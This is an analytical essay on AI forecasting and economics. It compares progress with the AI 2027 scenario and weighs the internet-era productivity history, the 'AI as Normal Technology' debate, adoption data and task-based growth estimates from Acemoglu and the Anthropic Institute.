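By August the AI Futures Project put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Part of the rise may have come about because the graders removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was badly wrong. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model scored 74.5. But revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

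Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace turns the pace into a date. In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, after 33 months.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
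| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace, which may not hold. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the dates in the top row to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI's acceleration of research, which had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, was five months ahead of it.

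A pace below 100 per cent doesn't show that the forecasters behind the scenario were too optimistic overall, because they wrote it around their most likely year, which can be earlier than their median. In 2025, Lifland's median for a milestone slightly harder than automated coding was 2030. If events continue at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, that milestone could still arrive before 2030, even though the scenario was too fast.

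### How far to move a capability forecast

The errors vary too much to correct every forecast date by the same amount. High scores on FrontierMath came more than three years before Todd expected them, the three-hour time horizon came eight months early, and progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast. For tasks that a program can check, the record supports giving more weight to the recent rate of progress and less to the older, slower trend. It also supports assigning a higher probability to early arrival.

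Correcting a forecast for past errors can repeat a correction the forecaster has already made. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have also moved their dates repeatedly. The date in a forecast from early 2025 probably needs to be moved earlier, but a forecast from November 2026 may already include the correction.

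Short-term accuracy may also be a poor guide to long-term accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats this relationship as an open question, which the institute hopes to study when its questions about 2030 resolve.

### Whether to move the growth forecast too

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades could still be right about the economy.

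There is still a reasonable case for moving growth forecasts earlier. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level models in 2035 and faster growth five years later. If correcting for the record moves the first date to 2031, the second should move to 2036, unless there is some reason for the gap to grow. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which measures what customers pay and not just how models perform on tests. Epoch AI notes that even the unusually bullish people in its survey expected only about half the actual revenue.

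Ordinary growth so far is also weak evidence against a later jump, as the example of AI output doubling every year showed. Suppose one theory gives a 98 per cent chance of no visible effect by the end of 2026, and another, which predicts a jump in the 2030s, gives 90 per cent. Someone who initially considered the two theories equally likely should now give the first a 52 per cent chance of being right.

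The growth forecasts, by contrast, have no past error to correct. Capability exceeded expectations without growth doing the same, which suggests, if anything, that a given gain in capability produces less growth in the short run than people assumed. Revenue of $100 billion a year doesn't change this conclusion much, since it is only about a third of one per cent of US GDP.

The capability record also relies heavily on tasks that are easy to score. Researchers build benchmarks from questions with checkable answers, and developers can train models on similar questions. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text tasks drawn from a US government database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 per cent in spring 2024 to just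 over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success grew by about 3 per cent a month, compared with 34 per cent a month on FrontierMath in 2025. The comparison is rough, because scores rise more slowly when tasks vary widely in difficulty. Still, a forecaster looking only at FrontierMath would have greatly overestimated how fast AI was improving at ordinary work.

The record of earlier forecasts gives a better reason to change the timing of a growth forecast than its size. If human-level models arrive four years sooner than expected, their economic effects will probably start sooner too, but perhaps by less than four years, because better models don't automatically replace old databases or change regulations. The record so far doesn't show whether growth will then reach 3 per cent or 30 per cent.

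## Comparing with the internet: adoption and productivity

Forecasters who expect gradual change often say that AI will be "like the internet", as the Anthropic Institute does in one of its scenarios. Checking that claim requires a number, and the most useful one comes from US labour productivity, which grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as it had before and then slowed again.

### What information technology did for productivity

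In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) estimated how much of that growth came from information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communication equipment. They counted the gains from businesses using more IT per hour worked and from the IT industry becoming more efficient.

| Period | Productivity growth per year | From IT | From everything else |
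|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–95 | 1.56% | 0.77 points | 0.79 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06% | 1.50 points | 1.56 points |
| 2004–12 | 1.56% | 0.64 points | 0.92 points |

Growth rose by 1.5 percentage points after 1995, and IT directly accounts for 0.73 of those points. Almost all the rest came from businesses outside the IT industry getting more out of the same workers and equipment. IT probably contributed to these gains too, for example when a retailer reorganised its warehouses around a new stock-control system, but growth accounting can't separate these gains from improvements that had nothing to do with computers.

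"Like the internet" can therefore mean that AI adds between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for about nine years. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year would grow by 2.7 to 3.5 per cent, which would be very good for a decade but nowhere near a jump in growth. It would end up 7 to 14 per cent larger than without the boost.

IT's share of the rise in productivity growth depends on the years chosen. An earlier estimate, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared 1996–99 with 1991–95 and attributed 0.82 percentage points of the 1.04-point rise to IT, or almost four-fifths. Productivity growth peaked at 4.3 per cent in 2002, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after the dot-com boom had collapsed. Those later gains owed less to new IT equipment, so including them lowers IT's share.

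The surge was also specific to the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that other rich economies didn't speed up in the same way, though they could buy the same computers. Access to the technology was evidently not enough to produce a surge.

Economists failed to predict either the start of the surge or its end. Byrne and colleagues compared several other forecasters' estimates of long-run productivity growth, which averaged 2.3 per cent a year in 2007 and 1.9 per cent in 2012–13. The actual rate after 2005 was 1.3 per cent. Gordon and Sayed (2024) put it at 1.1 per cent for 2010–19, the slowest of any decade on record. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the slowdown had cost the United States $10.9 trillion in lost output by 2018, or $95,000 per worker. Forecasters in 2007 expected the surge to continue just as it was ending, and they could make the same mistake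 after a few strong years of productivity growth from AI.

### Why the gains took so long

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as Solow's paradox. Oliner and Sichel (1994) argued that there was little to explain, because computers were still too small a part of the economy to have much effect.

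A type of equipment contributes to productivity growth roughly its share of income multiplied by the growth in the amount of it per hour worked. In the data of Byrne and colleagues, computer hardware accounted for just under 1 per cent of business income between 1974 and 1995 and added 0.18 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The amount of computer hardware per hour worked must therefore have grown by about 18 per cent a year, but this added little to productivity growth because the hardware's share of income was so small.

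Another explanation is that companies have to reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity. The economic historian Paul David made this case in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

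A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap a working one. Manufacturing productivity growth finally sped up in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

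Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later showed how such reorganisation distorts the statistics, an effect they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It buys new software, and ten workers spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Measured output falls to 90, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 33 per cent, so it looks too low while the company is investing and too high once the investment raises output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that correcting for this kind of hidden investment in computers and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity in 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

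The J-curve can easily become an excuse for flat productivity figures, which we would expect early in a J-curve but also from a technology that doesn't do much. Someone who appeals to the curve should be able to point to the hidden investment, such as staff time spent redesigning work, and give a date by which it should raise productivity.

The internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, the year the productivity surge began, so it can't have caused the early part of the surge. Computers are the better comparison because they had been spreading for years. About a quarter of American workers used one at work in 1984, and about half did in 1997.

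| Earlier technology | Lag before the gains | The same lag for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer (1981) | 14 years | 2036, counting from ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Microprocessor (1971) | 24 years | 2041, counting from the transformer in 2017 |
| Central power station (1882) | About 40 years | 2062, counting from ChatGPT in 2022 |

These dates are only illustrations, but they show that two people who both expect a pattern "like earlier technologies" can disagree by a quarter of a century. Growth may also come in more than one wave. Byrne and colleagues note that electrification brought roughly a decade of fast growth, then a slowdown, then another acceleration.

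### What GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay, so a free service enters it mainly through the advertising that funds it. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $300 for, GDP may fall by $300 even though the person gets the letter and keeps the money.

Economists have tried to measure the missing value by offering people money to give up a service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in one set of experiments that the typical Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. Counting that benefit would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. This is a lot for one website, but small beside the 1.5-point fall in productivity growth after 2004. Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown had reduced annual output by about $3 trillion, and that even the largest estimate of the uncounted value of digital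 services was less than a third of that.

Price measurement is another source of error. To calculate real output, statisticians have to judge how much better this year's computer is than last year's, and Byrne and colleagues suspected that official figures had substantially understated the fall in microprocessor prices. The same problem will arise with AI, since a subscription may cost the same each year while the model improves enormously. Forecasters who predict large benefits from AI should therefore say whether those benefits will appear in GDP, because a GDP forecast can fail even if people are much better off.

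### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based their forecast on this history. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) divides the path from a better model to a larger economy into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop better models | Shortages of computing power; researchers crowding around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
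| Innovation | Companies turn the models into products | Faults that appear only in real use; knowledge that nobody has written down | Trials with working professionals |
| Adoption | People and companies decide to use the products | Habits, training and distrust | Surveys of how many hours people use them |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit them | Reorganisation, regulation and the need for many parties to agree | Productivity and employment figures |

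"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It means that each stage from invention to adoption has its own speed limit, and that removing one limit leaves the others in place. The paper's argument for slow effects is meant to hold even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast.

The limits on adoption are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Such faults can take a long time to find. Developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades, because they can't let a car crash repeatedly in order to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero,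 by contrast, learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades, mainly because the adoption of electricity, computers and the internet did. They also argue that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to work machines can't yet do. On this view, a large part of the economy is never automated all at once.

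Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests two ways AI might avoid the pattern of slow adoption. AI could adapt itself to the job, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor. And companies that adopt AI without the usual caution could take customers from more cautious ones, as Uber did from taxi firms. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual first effects wouldn't imply that AI is like earlier technologies.

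That objection is right, as the earlier example of AI output doubling every year shows. But the historical argument also depends on people having to reorganise their work. The reply that AI could adapt itself is the more serious challenge, because such adaptation would remove much of that need. An AI that reads a company's old files, asks colleagues how things are done and remembers the answers would be much easier to adopt than a motor. Current models still do this poorly, so the reply is about future systems.

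### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many readers had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, but they said this misunderstood the thesis. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a strong one should change anyone's mind about it. They also admitted that the thesis might be wrong altogether, especially if AI began to improve itself.

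This makes the thesis hard to test with the evidence in the earlier sections. METR's time horizons and the mathematical results of 2026 are evidence about invention, the first of the four stages. Evidence against the thesis would have to come from hours of use, changes inside companies or productivity figures.

In *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs. Thompson observed that GDP growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5 per cent and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. These observations fit Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast, but they also fit a later jump in growth. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that their argument doesn't cover misuse, since a criminal needn't wait for an organisation to change its procedures.

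### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who had co-written *AI 2027*. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI* arrives, which they define as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates with others at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything those people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI came into use within a decade, and that AI will be at least as important as the internet in any case.

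Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether strong AGI is coming soon. *AI 2027* expected it to follow when AI automates AI research, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't produce it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

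The essay is useful for anyone combining a forecast date with a growth rate, because strong AGI requires much more than most definitions of a human-level language model do. A model could match freelancers on half the projects in the Remote Labor Index and still be unable to learn a job over six months. In that case, both sides would expect fairly ordinary growth, at least for a while.

Their shared prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 has held up poorly. By the end of 2026, more than two years before that date, AI had proved several famous conjectures. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so these proofs don't settle whether AI can make independent discoveries in chemistry or medicine. The *AI 2027* side has since moved its own dates earlier.

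### Karpathy, Patel and the 2 per cent trend

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel asked Karpathy to explain his forecast. Karpathy presented his date as a judgement. He said that agents couldn't yet learn continually or use a computer well, and that after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, he felt such problems were solvable but would take about a decade.

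He expected AI to keep the economy growing at 2 per cent a year, as earlier inventions had. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone didn't have an app store, and each improvement spread so slowly that GDP stayed on the same exponential curve. He also didn't regard self-improvement as new, because search engines and programming tools had already helped engineers build better technology.

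Patel replied that AGI would be different because it would be like adding billions of skilled workers, whereas most inventions make existing workers more productive. Talented immigrants find jobs or start companies without anyone redesigning the economy for them, and Patel thought AGI would do the same. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10 per cent a year for decades, and that growth had risen about tenfold in the Industrial Revolution without any single decisive invention.

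Karpathy answered that computers had also taken over human labour, and growth had stayed the same. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. He thought Patel was assuming a sudden leap to a system that could do everything, whereas real systems would do some things and fail at others. In call centres, for instance, he expected AI to take about 80 per cent of the work and pass the rest to people. But he said he was willing to be convinced either way.

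Karpathy's claim holds over the long run but not for the 1990s. US GDP grew by more than 4 per cent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, and productivity growth roughly doubled for nine years. Steady growth can also hide a large contribution from one technology. IT supplied about half of all productivity growth even in 1974–95, when Solow couldn't see its effect in the productivity statistics, so growth would probably have been much lower without it. AI could likewise be needed to keep growth at 2 per cent as older sources fade.

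But AI would blend into the GDP record like this only if it contributed about as much as IT did, between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points a year. We can't infer from that record whether AGI's contribution would be that size, because no earlier technology could do most of the work that people do.

We can test Patel's claim with the growth-accounting formula from the first section. Suppose AI workers double the effective workforce over ten years, and two-thirds of income goes to labour. Labour input would then grow by an extra 7.2 per cent a year, which adds 4.8 percentage points to growth. An economy growing at 2 per cent would grow at almost 7 per cent, even with no extra investment in equipment and no faster invention. So if AI is equivalent to more workers, it doesn't have to be superhuman to raise growth well above the 2 per cent trend.

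The weak point is the assumption that AI can replace whole workers. In Karpathy's call centre example, AI does 80 per cent of the work, so the people who remain can support at most five times as many calls as before, however good AI becomes at its share. AI that works only through text also can't repair a roof. Hong Kong and Shenzhen were catching up, using technology and equipment that already existed elsewhere, whereas a rich country with a billion AI workers would have to build much of their equipment itself.

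Karpathy's comparison is probably right for AI that does parts of jobs and needs people to integrate it, and Patel's for AI that can join a company and learn the work. AI's weakness at learning on the job, which Patel himself has emphasised, therefore matters more to the growth forecast than any exam score.

### How quickly people are adopting AI

AI has gained users much faster than the internet did. Some of the figures in the table come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who surveyed Americans about their use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The rest come from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the US Census Bureau, the International Telecommunication Union and a study of American workplaces by Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein.

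| Measure | AI | The internet at a similar age |
|---|---|---|
| American adults who use it | About 55% in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT | About 30% three years after it opened to commerce |
| Users worldwide | OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion a week in September 2026 | Fewer than 300 million in 1999 |
| American companies that use it | 3.7% in September 2023, about 10% in autumn 2025 | Almost 90% of larger workplaces by the end of 2000 |
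| Share of work hours in which people use it | 5.7% in August 2025 | No comparable figure |

The comparison of users favors AI, because in 1998 people often had to buy a computer before they could go online, while billions already had a phone and a connection when ChatGPT arrived. The comparison of companies favors the internet, because the AI figure includes very small firms and the internet figure doesn't. The Census Bureau's original question also covered only AI used to produce goods or services. When the bureau asked instead about AI used in any business function, the figure was almost twice as high.

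Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months as a record of curious people trying it out, and noted that a year later the number of users had apparently only doubled, from 100 to 200 million. Their criticism of the chart was fair, but the apparent slowdown didn't last, and the number of users has since grown sixfold.

More importantly, they distinguish *deployment*, which means making a product available, from diffusion. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent used it for help with a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

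Even people who use AI may not use the best models. Narayanan told O'Reilly that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of paying users chose them on a given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. This illustrates that habits change slowly, but that a better product can increase use without requiring people to change their habits.

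The internet's history has the same gap between having a technology and using it fully. By the end of 2000, almost 90 per cent of American workplaces with more than 100 employees had internet access, but only about one in eight used it for anything advanced, such as linking their systems to their suppliers'. About half of American adults were online that year, but online shopping made up about 1 per cent of retail sales, and its share did not reach 16 per cent until 2024.

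Growth depends on the *adoption share*, the fraction of the work AI could usefully help with that people actually use it for. Suppose AI could help with 40 per cent of all work hours. If people use it in 5.7 per cent of all hours, the adoption share is 14 per cent, even though more than half of adults use AI. Better models can lower this share while use is rising, because they increase the amount of work AI could help with.

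The 2024 survey also allows a rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor report that using AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, so each hour with AI was about 25 per cent more productive. At 5.7 per cent of hours, the total gain would be 1.4 per cent. At the 18 per cent that the LEAP panel's experts expected for 2030, it would be 4.5 per cent. The extra 3.1 per cent, spread over about five years, comes to 0.6 percentage points a year, close to the 0.7 points that IT directly added to growth in the surge. If AI doesn't become much more useful per hour, the panel's adoption forecast therefore implies an effect on productivity growth similar to the internet's.

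### Checking whether the comparison is fair

The comparison with the internet depends on several assumptions, and it can fail in either direction.

| What the comparison assumes | Sign that AI will do more | Sign that AI will do less |
|---|---|---|
| AI does parts of jobs and people do the rest | Companies hand over whole jobs and keep output up without rehiring | Companies bring back the staff they replaced |
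| AI doesn't learn a job as an employee does | Models left in one job for six months improve as much as a new employee | Users still have to correct the same mistakes each week |
| Companies must reorganise to gain much | Gains appear within months, or new firms built around AI take over established markets | Companies reorganise and still gain little |
| Use deepens over a decade or more | AI use passes 18% of work hours well before 2030 | Use stays below 10% although most workers have tried it |
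| Each hour with AI saves a moderate amount of time | The gain per hour rises far above 25% | Checking the AI's work takes up most of the time saved |
| The boost to productivity is about as large as IT's | Productivity grows by well over 3.3% a year for several years | Growth stays near 1.5% into the late 2030s |

The signs in the first two rows should appear earliest, because they concern changes inside individual companies. Productivity figures take longer to show an effect and can be misleading. Productivity grew by 3.6 per cent in 2009 and 3.4 per cent in 2010, faster than the average for the internet-era surge, but this was a by-product of the recession, and growth fell to zero in 2011.

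## Calculating the gain in output from tasks done by AI

A forecaster who has estimated what AI can do and how widely people use it can turn those estimates into a gain in productivity by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × adoption share × gain per task

The calculation weights tasks by what employers pay for them, so if AI affects 20 per cent of tasks, it affects work that earns 20 per cent of all wages. It includes labour's share because wages are only part of a country's income, about 60 per cent in the United States. The adoption share is the fraction of the affected work that people do with AI, and the gain per task is the saving on that work.

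Suppose AI affects 20 per cent of tasks, people use it for half of that work, and it makes the work 10 per cent cheaper. TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. If this one-off gain is spread over six years, it adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and then stops.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula is based on *Hulten's theorem*, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, when one activity in an efficient economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by that improvement multiplied by the activity's share of spending.

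For example, suppose a country spends 1 per cent of its income on bookkeeping, and new software cuts that cost by 10 per cent. The country can keep the same books and have 0.1 per cent of its income left over. It might use the saving to do more bookkeeping, or move some bookkeepers to other work, but for a small change this choice hardly affects the total gain. In an efficient economy, the last hour of every kind of work is worth what it costs, so moving an hour from one use to another adds almost nothing.

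The theorem is exact only for small changes. Once bookkeeping is nearly free, another 10 per cent cut saves almost nothing, but a forecaster who still uses the original 1 per cent share will add another 0.1 per cent to output. Economists usually express larger gains as natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means that productivity on the task rises by a factor of e^0.45, or 1.57, and the task's cost falls by 36 per cent. Logarithms make successive gains easier to add up, but they don't correct for the changing share.

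### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to estimate AI's effect over ten years. The inputs behind his early draft were roughly these:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | Industry data |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 0.20 | Ratings of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Adoption share | 0.23 | A study of how often computer vision would be worth its cost |
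| Gain per task | 0.27 | The average of two experiments, on customer support and professional writing |

The product is 0.0071, which means a TFP gain of 0.71 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. When he allowed for harder tasks, the ten-year gain fell to less than 0.55 per cent.

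Other economists got figures about ten times as large. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Tyler Cowen said he would have found 0.71 percentage points *a year* plausible. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at almost the same number, 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

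Moderate changes to the inputs are enough to produce a tenfold disagreement, without anyone having made a serious mistake. If AI affects 40 per cent of tasks instead of 20, the adoption share is 60 per cent instead of 23, and the gain per task is 0.5 instead of 0.27, the result is 0.57 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent over ten years. None of these values is outlandish for the mid-2030s.

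Acemoglu's adoption share looks like the weakest input. Computer vision often needs cameras and a custom-built system, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in minutes. The adoption figures in the previous section also suggest that his total is too low. If AI made 5.7 per cent of work hours 25 per cent more productive (a log gain of 0.22), the TFP gain by August 2025 was already 0.6 × 0.057 × 0.22 = 0.0075, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade. The gain would be smaller if workers spent some of the saved time on longer breaks, or if AI raised productivity less in ordinary use than in experiments.

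*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that the calculation leaves out AI's effect on research. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI merely led more fields to rely on heavy computing. Better values for the four inputs wouldn't fix this omission, because the formula only covers savings on existing work.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the same calculation inside a model of the whole US economy. It was written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. Acemoglu and 17 other economists commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse it.

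The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 per cent have *cognitive* occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work. The rest do jobs such as construction, cooking and driving, which AI doesn't directly affect in the model. All the scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI affecting 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and people using it for a tenth of that work. The scenarios then diverge over the period to the start of 2030.

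In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of tasks by 2030, the adoption share is 40 per cent, and the gain per task is 0.45. The formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or a TFP gain of about 3 per cent. The exact solution is 0.029, because people spend a smaller share of their income on tasks that have become cheap.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
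| Adoption share | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP gain from the formula | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| TFP gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra capital by 2030 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| **GDP gain by 2030** | **1.6%** | **8.3%** | **32.4%** |
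| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | **2.4%** | **5.4%** | **15.4%** |

The gains are relative to an economy without AI, which would grow by 2 per cent a year. Growth jumps only in the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario, it is slightly faster than the 4.7 per cent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, describes the modest scenario as having roughly the same impact as the internet. That seems to overstate AI's impact in that scenario. Information technology directly added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth during the 1995–2004 surge, while AI's contribution to GDP growth in the modest scenario reaches only 0.4 points by 2030. People also do just 4 per cent of tasks with AI in 2030 in the scenario, although they were already using it in 5.7 per cent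 of work hours in 2025. The two measures differ because Korinek and colleagues count assistance at half weight and ignore tasks for which people rarely use AI. Still, some reviewers thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible, and they were probably right.

The share of tasks AI affects is hard to estimate. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The answers from people in cognitive occupations implied that AI would be able to do 71 per cent of cognitive work by 2030, but their median estimate for their own jobs was 27 per cent of their working hours.

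The cognitive group makes up 62 per cent of employment, so these answers correspond to 0.44 and 0.17 of all tasks. With the substantial scenario's other inputs, the TFP gain is 4.8 per cent using the first answer and 1.8 per cent using the second. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know about parts of their job that a list of tasks leaves out.

Estimates of the gain per task vary at least as much. The scenarios start from gains of 0.30 to 0.45, which come from trials and companies that adopted AI early. An estimate based on people's conversations with Anthropic's model Claude was 1.6, which means AI makes the work almost five times as productive. Trials are the better guide to a whole job, because people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at.

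### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1 per cent and GDP by 8.3 per cent. Most of the difference comes from investment. When AI takes over a task, data centres and software do work that employers used to pay people to do, so capital becomes more valuable and companies buy more of it.

The growth-accounting formula from the first section shows how much this adds. The 13.8 per cent of extra capital is 0.129 in logarithms, and capital's share of income averages about 0.42 over the period, so the extra capital contributes 0.054. TFP adds 0.031, and slightly higher unemployment subtracts 0.005. The total is 0.080, which is equivalent to the 8.3 per cent rise in GDP.

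The result therefore depends heavily on how much capital investors will supply. In the model, investors supply 3 per cent more capital for each 1 per cent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than this. They chose the higher figure because investors around the world can finance computing equipment, and companies can build the equipment within a year or two.

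| GDP gain by 2030 if each 1% rise in capital's earnings brings forth | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more capital | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3% more capital (the main case) | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| 6% more capital | 9.1% | 37.2% |
| Unlimited capital at the old rate | 10.0% | 43.3% |

The main case looks too optimistic for the extreme scenario. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 56 per cent more would cost about two years of GDP. The economy would have to add nearly all of this in three and a half years, spending more than half of a normal year's GDP on it every year, on top of ordinary investment. Even the 1 per cent case would require a third of a year's GDP annually. A forecaster who expects AI to raise GDP by a third by 2030 should be able to explain where the economy would get this money and the power stations and chip factories it has to pay for.

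### Strong models with slow adoption

The three scenarios increase capability and adoption together, so they don't show which of the two matters more. A more useful test for someone with a short timeline is to keep the extreme scenario's capability but use the modest scenario's adoption share:

0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.048

This is a third of the extreme scenario's 0.144. Korinek and colleagues don't publish this combination. It and the other mixed cases below are this report's own calculations from their inputs.

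| TFP gain by 2030, from the formula | Adoption share 0.20 | Adoption share 0.40 | Adoption share 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest capability (0.20 of tasks, gain 0.30) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial capability (0.30 of tasks, gain 0.45) | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Extreme capability (0.50 of tasks, gain 0.80) | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Extreme capability with slow adoption gives almost the same gain as substantial capability with fast adoption. Most of the 4.8 per cent gain would come after mid-2026, adding about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is close to the full increase in labour productivity growth after 1995. So even if a forecaster is right that models will be able to do half of the economy's tasks by 2030, the productivity statistics could show only something like another internet boom.

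GDP would rise by more than TFP here too. With the extreme scenario's high rate of replacement and no extra unemployment, the model gives a GDP gain of about 12 per cent in this case, compared with 43 per cent for the full extreme scenario on the same basis. The 12 per cent figure depends on the same generous assumption about capital, but it shows that strong AI can matter economically even when adoption is slow.

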